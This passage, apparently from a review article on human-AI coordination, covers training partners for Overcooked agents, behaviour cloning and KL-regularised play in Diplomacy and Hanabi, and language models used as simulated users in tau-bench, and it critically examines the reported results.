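When GAMMA learned from artificial populations, it raised the score in all six comparisons, and five of the gains were statistically significant. This is good evidence that generated partners are more useful than the population they come from. When it learned from human games alone, it helped in one kitchen but not in the other, probably because there were so few games.

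The version aimed at people scored highest in both kitchens, but by less than the paper claims. The text reports gains over the best earlier methods of 60 per cent in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent in Multi-strategy Counter, but the scores in the table work out to gains of 20 and 9 per cent. The 60 per cent figure matches the lead over CoMeDi, which was not the best earlier method in Counter Circuit. In Multi-strategy Counter, the lead over the behaviour-cloned model was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

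Participants mostly rated higher-scoring agents as better at coordinating with them. There were exceptions, such as CoMeDi, which they rated highly in Counter Circuit despite its middling score. Participants liked agents that seemed to adapt to them and complained about moves that seemed random.

GAMMA cannot generate partners that use a strategy missing from its source population. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from them didn't either, and agents trained with either group did badly in Multi-strategy Counter. Small human datasets are also risky. In an earlier round of tests, fine-tuning the whole model on human games gave 92 points in Counter Circuit but only 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, for which Liang and colleagues had just 11 games. Fine-tuning only the decoder gave 83 and 104 points, respectively.

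### Varying the kitchen

Cross-environment cooperation, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps self-play but varies the kitchen. A program generates new layouts with the onions, pots and serving counter in different places. A habit like "always use the top pot" no longer works reliably, so the agent has to learn more general rules. Zhang and colleagues report that varying the layouts alone produced agents that worked well with people. When Jha and colleagues also varied the partners, the agents performed poorly.

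Zhang and colleagues show why training in varied environments may not be enough. In their foraging game, two agents on a grid score only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or FCP failed when the goals moved to new positions. Agents from cross-environment training handled new positions but did worse with new partners, because moving the goals does not settle which one to choose. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, the cross-environment agents earned about half as much as an agent trained on varied partners and positions together. They also followed different conventions in the kitchens, with some going clockwise in Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise.

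Their combined method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, trains self-play agents on generated kitchens and saves each at an early, middle and late stage. It then trains a new agent with these saved agents as partners, also on generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game from its observations and its own action. Because the next state also depends on the partner's action, predicting it well requires some model of the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this extra task.

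Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online to play with the agents. Each person played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method scored significantly higher than every other method, including FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and cross-environment training alone. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the single-kitchen methods had trained in the one where they were tested. But each of its agents trained for 3 billion steps, so longer training may explain some of its lead.

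### Blocked states, steered teams and written strategies

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) creates varied partners without changing the kitchen. Kang, Lee and colleagues choose a state the agent has visited before, such as standing at a certain spot with an onion, and penalise a partner for coming near it. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds a detour. Different blocked states produce different detours, each sensible but slightly inefficient. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and it never learns which state is blocked.

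Blocking the only route to the plates would make a partner useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the loss in value, ΔV, from blocking each state, and gradually shift towards choosing states to block with probability proportional to exp(−ΔV). A block that reduces value by three units more than another is then chosen about a twentieth as often.

The benefit of state blocking is clearest in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, which allows 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs. FCP raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

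Kang and colleagues then tested seven methods with 40 people in all five standard kitchens, so each person played 35 one-minute games. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and received the best ratings for smooth coordination. Pairs delivered an average of 2.9 soups per game with state blocking, 2.6 with E3T, 2.1 with MEP, 1.4 with both FCP and GAMMA, and 1.2 with self-play. State blocking borrows E3T's random actions and action prediction, so the blocking itself may add only about one soup every three games.

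Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that varied training partners are not enough if none of them has discovered good teamwork. This is a particular risk in their Pipeline kitchens, where onions must pass through a long chain before anyone earns a point. When Sheng and Paleja build the partner population, they give an agent a bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to take a useful action within the next four steps. A second network learns to identify which of the population's five teams the current game most resembles, based on the last 20 steps of play. During training, the final agent earns another bonus whenever play shifts towards the style of a higher-scoring team.

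Their study had 30 participants. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other twenty formed ten pairs that each shared the kitchen with one. Everyone played three kitchens with each of three agents. Of twelve planned comparisons with MEP and GAMMA, team steering was significantly ahead in four:

- In Pipeline with one person, it scored 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA.
- In Forced Coordination with two people, it scored 479.1, against 435.1 and 423.0.

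In Pipeline, the comparison with GAMMA gave a p-value of 0.0039, the smallest possible for a two-sided test on ten people after the correction used, so presumably all ten did better with team steering. The eight other comparisons do not establish whether team steering helps elsewhere. Participants still trusted the artificial teammates less than the human ones.

*PopGen*, by Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to create the partners. The model lists many possible styles of play, such as a cook who only brings onions to the pot, selects the most realistic and specific ones, and writes a program for each. A second model checks whether the program's play follows the description, and further attempts correct the failures. The method targets differences that people would recognise as strategies, so two cooks who carry the same onions along different routes do not count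 as diverse, although they would under a measure based on movement.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the resulting agent in four games with scripted partners it had not trained with, and it had the highest average score in each game. In Overcooked, it divided its work almost evenly between filling pots, starting them, collecting soup and serving it, whereas the FCP agent never put an onion in a pot. With its least compatible partner, the PopGen agent averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for FCP. The results varied so much between the five training runs (standard deviation 44.6) that some runs must have scored close to zero. The test also favors the method, because hand-written specialists resemble the partners in PopGen's population more closely than people do.

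### Adapting during a game

Most of these agents stop learning once training ends, so they can adapt to a new partner only through their memory of the current game. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this adaptation in their agent's internal state. A simple classifier could use that state to identify whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose during the game. When they applied the same classifier to games with people, the players it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, especially those of higher-scoring players. It seems to pick up a partner's general skill, but there is less evidence that it recognises an individual's plans.

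In state blocking, removing the prediction of the partner's next action lowered cross-play scores from 168 to 142 in Counter Circuit and from 316 to 193 in Coordination Ring. Liang and colleagues tried a more direct approach, giving their agent the partner's style variable z as an input so that it could estimate z during play and respond to it. The agent learned faster at first, but its performance later declined as it over-fitted to the encoder.

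### Do rankings with simulated partners hold with people?

Tests with human proxies can identify a strong method. State blocking came first in all five kitchens with both proxies and people, and GAMMA improved on its source populations in both cases. But the tests are unreliable when an agent has trained with a model similar to the proxy. With proxies, the version of GAMMA aimed at people did not do much better than the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human model. With people in Counter Circuit, it scored 91.1, compared with 53.5 for that agent.

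Cross-play between artificial agents can be even more misleading. In Kang and colleagues' tests, FCP averaged 224 in cross-play over the five kitchens, compared with 126 for E3T and 108 for MEP, but E3T and MEP both delivered more soups than FCP when playing with people. Much of FCP's cross-play lead came from a very high score in Asymmetric Advantages, though FCP also outscored both in each of the other four kitchens.

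Language models are no more reliable as test partners. Sheng and Paleja had GPT-5-mini play as an agreeable, an extraverted and a neurotic teammate. Averaged over all settings, GAMMA scored 158.6 with these partners and MEP 133.7, yet MEP scored higher than GAMMA with people in both settings listed above. In two-player Pipeline, team steering beat MEP by 107 per cent with the language models but by 16 per cent with people. Ordinary simulated partners gave a much closer estimate of 17 per cent.

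Studies with people disagree with one another as well. Three of them compared MEP with GAMMA:

| Study | Setting and measure | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Counter Circuit, points | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | Multi-strategy Counter, points | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Kang and colleagues | Five kitchens, soups per game | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Sheng and Paleja | Pipeline, one person, points | 217.0 | 173.7 |
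| Sheng and Paleja | Forced Coordination, two people, points | 435.1 | 423.0 |

GAMMA wins in the study that introduced it and loses in the other two. In every study with people described here from 2024 onwards, the researchers' own method came first. This need not involve bad faith, since researchers know their own method best and have more reason to tune it, as Kang and colleagues did separately for each kitchen. Differences in layouts, population sizes and amounts of training could also change the ranking. An independent comparison, with the same training budget for every method and fresh participants, would be more useful than another new method.

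The short games further limit the conclusions. A one-minute game yields one to three soups, so a single late delivery changes the score a lot. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose between games as people learned. Sheng and Paleja's game waited for every player to choose an action before advancing, which removed the time pressure that makes human partners slow and error-prone in the other studies. None of these experiments shows how a partnership develops over hours or weeks.

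Good scores in the standard kitchen layouts, where both players see everything, may be weak evidence of performance on tasks in which partners must share hidden information. Agents trained in a single kitchen can fail even in new kitchens of the same kind. FCP, MEP and CoMeDi all did when Zhang and colleagues tested them on 100 newly generated layouts.

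## Training with models fitted to human play

A population of artificial partners contains human habits only by luck. The direct alternative is to record people playing and fit a training partner to the recordings. The usual method is behaviour cloning. From recorded pairs of what a player could see, s, and the action they took, a, a neural network learns the policy τ that maximises

Σ log τ(a|s)

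over all the recorded decisions, as in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiment.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad player

Dizdarević and colleagues trained models, or clones, to imitate human Hanabi players, using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The two clones for three-player games picked the move a person had made about half the time, out of some 30 possible moves. But when each played with copies of itself, one lost all its lives and scored zero in 66 per cent of games, and the other did so in 76 per cent. People averaged 23 points out of 25 in the three-player games that the researchers released.

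The clone has learned only from situations that people reached. Eventually it makes a mistake that few people would make, which leads to a situation with few or no examples in the data. Its next move is then more likely to be wrong too, and the game becomes even less like the recorded ones. Tests of single predictions do not detect these accumulating errors, because each test starts from a situation that people reached.

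A two-player game of Hanabi lasts about 65 turns. Suppose a clone makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of turns in familiar positions. If it always recovers, it makes 0.65 mistakes per game on average. In the worst case, every move after the first mistake is also bad. The chance that the first mistake has happened by turn t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over 65 turns gives an average of 17.5 bad moves, 27 times as many. The worst-case damage can grow with the square of the game's length, as it can with a slightly inaccurate partner.

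Real clones fall between the two extremes. The two-player Hanabi clones, which were trained on more than twice as many games, matched people's moves 66 to 71 per cent of the time and scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games. Hanabi's scoring also penalizes repeated mistakes unusually harshly.

### One clone for many people

A clone also blends the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Maia chess models, which each learned from about 10 million online games between players in a narrow band of ratings. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position is often sound, and the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate. Strong players plan ahead, which is harder to copy, and the model of players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they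 are, except in very fast games. A set of clones therefore covers a narrower range of skill than the people they imitate.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that a model cloned from Hanabi players of mixed ability tends to play at a middling level. A policy trained with this clone gets little practice with strong partners.

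A clone fitted to recorded human play may also respond unrealistically to a policy that is still learning. The policy may try strange moves that no person made in the recordings, and the clone's responses to them are more or less arbitrary. If a response happens to be useful, training rewards the move and the policy learns to rely on that response. A person who sees the same move may instead become confused, abandon their usual habits or quit the game.

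Dizdarević and colleagues note in defence of such models that a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. Their Hanabi clones take the whole history of the game as input, so a partner's unexpected move changes what they do next. But the clones have learned only how people respond to other people. They also carry nothing over from one game to the next, whereas Carroll and colleagues' participants learned to work around the self-play agent's habits.

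### A penalty for departing from human play

Human-regularised learning uses the clone as a reference point. The policy π tries to earn a high return while staying close to the human-like policy τ:

maximise E[return] − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here KL(π‖τ) is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions that π takes, and λ sets the price of departing from human behaviour. For a single decision in which action a has expected return Q(a), the best policy is

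π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, but A is worth 5 points and B 6. The odds of B against A are then (0.1/0.9)·exp(1/λ).

| λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

The policy copies people when λ is large and takes the extra point when λ is small. The penalty also discourages moves that people almost never make far more than moves that are only uncommon. If only one person in 10,000 would choose B, then at λ = 0.25 the policy chooses it 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 86 per cent. If A and B are worth the same, the policy keeps the human split of 90 to 10 at any λ above zero. This matters most for conventions, where the return gives no reason to prefer the one people use, and even a small penalty can lead the policy to choose it.

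### Diplomacy without messages

The best-known tests of this idea come from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes down their orders in secret and reveals them at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order names exactly the attack that the other player ordered. Players need allies to get far, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player a share of one point in proportion to the square of their number of centres. Seven equal players would average 14.3 per cent each.

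*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games (78 per cent after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, one DORA scored only 11 per cent among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORAs also did poorly among copies from a separate training run, with one copy from either run scoring between 3 and 8 per cent among six from the other.

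The same method was superhuman against a single opponent but below average when it needed allies. Starting training from human games helped a great deal. An agent that began this way and kept its human-trained network for proposing moves scored 36 per cent among six SearchBots, though only 3 per cent among six DORAs.

Jacob and colleagues introduced the penalty in a search method called piKL. On each turn, their Diplomacy agent uses a clone to pick up to 30 likely actions for each player and estimates the value of each combination. It then looks for an equilibrium in which every player maximises the penalised objective. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a λ of 0.1 already pulls the agent strongly towards human play. At that setting, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did, and its score was 1.4 times the clone's. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than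 the same search with no penalty. DORA matched only 29 per cent of human orders. These tests used 226 recorded games, plus matches against other programs, and involved no live players.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty during self-play. It also replaces the single λ with a range of values, so some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mainly pursue points. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes the other players could be any of these types but uses a very small λ for its own play. It can therefore respond well to human-like players without copying their mistakes.

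The researchers then ran 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
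| BRBot | Best response to the clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of the opposition and each player's assigned country. It gives good evidence against self-play from scratch, since Diplodocus-High leads DORA by nearly three standard errors. The evidence that the penalty improves on a simple best response to the clone is much weaker, with a lead of four points and a standard error of almost six. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate the two methods or show that Diplodocus beats the best humans.

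In games among artificial agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the clone of human play blunders more than people do, so a best response to it relies on mistakes that people make less often. Three expert players who judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which also chose a version of Diplodocus, both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

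### Cicero and the game with messages

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every turn. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, an agent they built for this version. They trained its language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on 40,408 recorded games with dialogue, containing nearly 13 million messages. A planning program chooses Cicero's intended moves and the desired moves for its ally, and the language model writes a message to fit them. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

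piKL does the planning. In Cicero the clone reads the conversation as well as the board, so if England promises to retreat, the clone expects a retreat. On its own, though, it can pick up misleading links between what people say and what they do. piKL corrects for this by also asking whether England would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero then picks the move that does best against its predictions, with a smaller λ for itself than for the other players.

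Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were facing an AI agent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, which the paper describes as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. Because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, the opponents' average follows directly from Cicero's, and an equal share of 14.3 per cent is a more useful comparison.

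Players in the league had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's occasional errors go unnoticed. Cicero's planning modelled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. The league result shows that the whole system worked with people. Because no version without the penalty played in the league, the contribution of human-regularised planning has to be inferred from the earlier experiments.

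### From Diplomacy to Hanabi and driving

Hu and colleagues later used the penalty at three stages in Hanabi. They first improved a clone by repeatedly having it search ahead with the penalty and then training it to imitate the resulting games. This raised its score with copies of itself from 19.7 to between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the skill level it was set to imitate. They then trained a best response to this stronger model, with a smaller penalty that mainly settles near-ties in favour of the human move. Finally, the agent searches ahead with the penalty during live games to catch disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions. In tests with people, it outperformed human experts at playing with a varied group of strangers. With expert partners, it also outperformed an ordinary best response to a clone, a comparison that the Diplomacy tournament had left open.

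Drivers rely on conventions too, for example about who goes first at a four-way stop. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play with a small penalty for departing from a policy cloned from recorded human driving. The cars reached their goals in 93 per cent of cases and drove more like the recorded drivers than cars trained without the penalty. Dizdarević and colleagues cite this as evidence that the method works in driving as well as in games.

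*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), argues for self-play instead. Its policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and no human data, yet it outperformed earlier methods on three driving benchmarks, some of which use recorded traffic. The paper also reports that the policy's driving looks realistic compared with human references.

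In both studies, the human partners were recordings and the rest of the traffic was simulated, so neither policy was tested with real drivers on a road. Recorded cars have a clone's weakness in its most extreme form, because they follow their original paths whatever the policy does. If the policy pulls out late, a recorded car may hit it where a person would have braked, and an odd hesitation that might confuse a person has no effect on the recorded car.

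The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. Diplomacy players have to coordinate among themselves, while lane markings, signals and right-of-way rules settle many of the choices drivers face, and a simulator can build these into its maps and rewards. The dispute is about behavior the rules don't settle, such as how people merge in heavy traffic or let each other through on a narrow street. Only tests with drivers who can respond to the policy would show whether large-scale self-play gets that behavior right.

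### Human proxies for Hanabi

Regularisation can also produce better test partners. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues took the clones that often lost all their lives and trained them further in self-play, penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour. This produced four proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player, which score zero in fewer than 1 per cent of games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies average 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies average 20.9 and 21.2.

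The researchers tested in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. On games held out from training, the proxies matched 63 per cent of people's moves in two-player games and about 44 per cent in three-player games, 3 to 8 percentage points below the original clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. When paired with the original clones, they usually either did very well or failed completely, which suggests that the proxies and clones shared conventions but that the clones were fragile.

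The similar rates of hinting are weak evidence about conventions, since two teams could hint equally often but mean opposite things by their hints. The games with the clones are stronger evidence, but the proxies began as copies of those clones, so these games are not an independent check. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real test would be games between the proxies and people, which they have not yet run. All the recorded players also came from one online community with its own conventions, so a good score with the proxies does not guarantee good play with people who learned the game from its printed rules.

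Entrants to the challenge play 1,000 games with the proxies and may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. They can also take a prediction test, whose loss is lower when the agent gives a higher probability to the moves that people made. These were the first results:

| Agent | Two players, points | Two players, prediction loss | Three players, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 | – |
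| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | – | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | – | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone of the full data* | *22.59* | *5.00* | *18.80* |
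| *Proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *0.54* | *20.86* |

The entries in italics had access to the full data and are included for reference. Among the others, the clone predicted people's moves best but played worst with the proxies. The best response to a clone predicted moves poorly but scored nine times as much as the clone with two players. An agent can evidently work well with human-like partners without choosing the moves they would choose.

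With two players, off-belief learning beat every method that used the small human dataset, even though it uses no human data. With the full dataset, a plain best response to a clone nearly matched the proxies themselves. This suggests that the main obstacle was the small dataset, and that cloning may be good enough when there are many recordings. The full-data result is flattering, though, because the clone and the proxies came from the same recordings. Off-belief learning had scored about four points less with an earlier cloned human model, and that clone's own breakdowns may explain part of the difference.

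DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games per setting. Telling it the players' conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but at least half of those games still ended with a score of zero. With three players, it came first among the entries without full data, in a comparison that did not include off-belief learning. Newer models may do much better.

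### Language models as stand-ins for players

A developer without recordings of human play might ask a language model to play the person. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tried this in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each earn 5 points for catching a stag together, or 1 point for catching a hare alone. They told the model the distances between the hunters and their prey on a small grid and asked for a one-word answer, "stag" or "hare". They then compared its answers on 15 boards with earlier choices by 30 ordinary participants and by expert judges.

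The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, agreed fairly well with the experts, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.60 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 30 participants scored only 0.07. Justus and Baber count the models' agreement with experts as a success, but it is a drawback if the models are meant to stand in for ordinary players, who evidently chose differently. The models also ran at temperature zero, so they gave essentially the same answer each time they received the same prompt, unlike a group of 30 people, whose answers vary.

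Adding "You are risk averse" or a similar line to the prompt shifted the models' choices towards hares or stags. This gives a developer some control over the mixture of partners, but finding the right mixture for a particular group of people still requires data on those people. In a final experiment, the models moved a hunter step by step. Their paths looked similar to those of 10 people, but Justus and Baber compared them only by eye. The other hunter followed a script throughout, and no policy was trained with the models as partners, so the study does not show whether such training would help an agent work with people.

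## How language models playing users differ from people

A user simulator is a language model that plays the part of a user, such as a customer seeking help. The model has to explain a problem over several messages, answer questions and react when something goes wrong, which is more than a stag hunt game requires, where a player can choose stag or hare in one word. Most developers build a role-playing simulator, which is a general assistant model given a role and a goal in its prompt. A fine-tuned simulator has had further training on messages that real users wrote.

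τ-bench uses a role-playing simulator for its customers. In one shop task, which *Lost in Simulation* reproduces, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is in stock, they want to exchange only the thermostat. The agent cannot see these instructions, so its job is much easier if the customer explains the keyboard condition in the first message.

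### Comparing simulated customers with people

Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people each work through all 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They compared the resulting 495 conversations with those of 31 simulators on four dimensions of behaviour. The table gives examples of each dimension. GPT-4o is a general assistant model, while UserLM-8B is a small model fine-tuned to write like a user.

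| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Names of orders, emails and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
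| Clarification | Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". Later the participant could not say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in polite, complete sentences and finished in three turns.

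Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours with word lists and text patterns. This works well for message length but less well for reactions to errors. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach, so a customer who wants a red suitcase instead of a blue one can raise that count even when nothing has gone wrong.

To combine the results into one number, the User-Sim Index (USI), they first score each measure by comparing the simulator's value M with the human value H:

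score = 100 × 2·min(M,H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) = 48, and its share of short messages scores 7. Averaging the measures within each dimension gives D1 to D4. The index then adds two components:

- ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's pass rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the absolute difference in each band, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks.
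- MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average difference between the participants' survey ratings and a model's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Communication style, including how often the writer uses dashes, accounts for about two fifths of this difference.

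A developer who only wants to predict the agent's pass rate therefore can't rely on a high index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8 points, as low as the error between groups of people, but its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest. DeepSeek-V3.1's calibration error was 12 points.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. The comparison includes no model released after early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

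### Pass rates and ratings

The agent passed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It passed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent with the easiest, and fewer with the four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower pass rates to the fine-tuned models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. One of these models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

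Simulators are also used to judge the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations using the same survey the participants had filled in. Compared with the participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-level scale and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

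It is hard to tell from a transcript how the user felt. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an AI assistant, then go back through each conversation and report their satisfaction and frustration turn by turn. A language model's ratings of the transcripts correlated only weakly with these reports, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.17 (1 would mean an identical ranking). Other people who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12 to 0.16. They agreed fairly well with the model, at 0.49 to 0.58, so the model was a reasonable substitute for an outside reader, though not for asking the participants themselves.

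τ-bench's automatic check of the final database and the agent's replies often disagrees with customers too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered 70.6 per cent of the failed conversations successful and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither side is always right. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request earns a pass but leaves the customer without what they wanted, and a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order.

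Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator by telling it how people behave. On 50 tasks, they prompted it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6, and the share expressing frustration fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent even though the prompt had asked for it. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

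### How far to trust the human baseline

Participants playing customers can misread their instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, an error real customers can't make because they have no instructions. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. It attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulators to the customer alone. If many of the human errors come from the role-play, the pass rate would be higher with real customers than with participants, and simulators would inflate it less than they appear to. Real customers bring other difficulties, though, such as not knowing exactly what they want.

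Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those that passed. One criterion was whether the participant had made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screen removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confused conversations that a deployed agent has to handle.

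Audits have also found faulty tasks and scoring errors in this version of τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and simulators faced the same tasks, which largely protects the comparison, though perhaps not completely. A check that accepts only one end state penalises reasonable alternatives, and people may settle for those more often than simulators do.

All the human participants lived in the United States and talked to the same agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test without human participants, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same.

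### Do simulators underestimate success on hard tasks?

*Lost in Simulation*, an earlier study from January 2026, used only shop tasks and had GPT-4o as the agent. It first ran all 115 tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent stayed the same, but its pass rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Part of this gap may come from newer models having seen τ-bench tasks in training.

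To choose tasks for the test with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing the customer. They picked three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five, 18 in total, and each participant attempted four. With US participants, the agent passed 45.2 per cent of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, it passed 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never passed in simulation and 39.0 per cent on those it had passed three times out of five.

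The researchers conclude that simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators generally inflate success, but much of the conflict may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the same five simulator runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to compare the simulator with people. If the agent passes a task 20 per cent of the time, it has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵). The bottom level therefore contains some tasks on which the agent did worse than usual by chance, and it would do better on these in new runs with any customer, including the same simulator. The top level contains some tasks on which it did better than usual by chance.

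A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the tasks' true pass rates with the simulator are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. A task with k passes in five runs then has an expected pass rate of (k + 1)/7 on the next run:

| Passes in five runs | Rate used for sorting | Expected rate on a new run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
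| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
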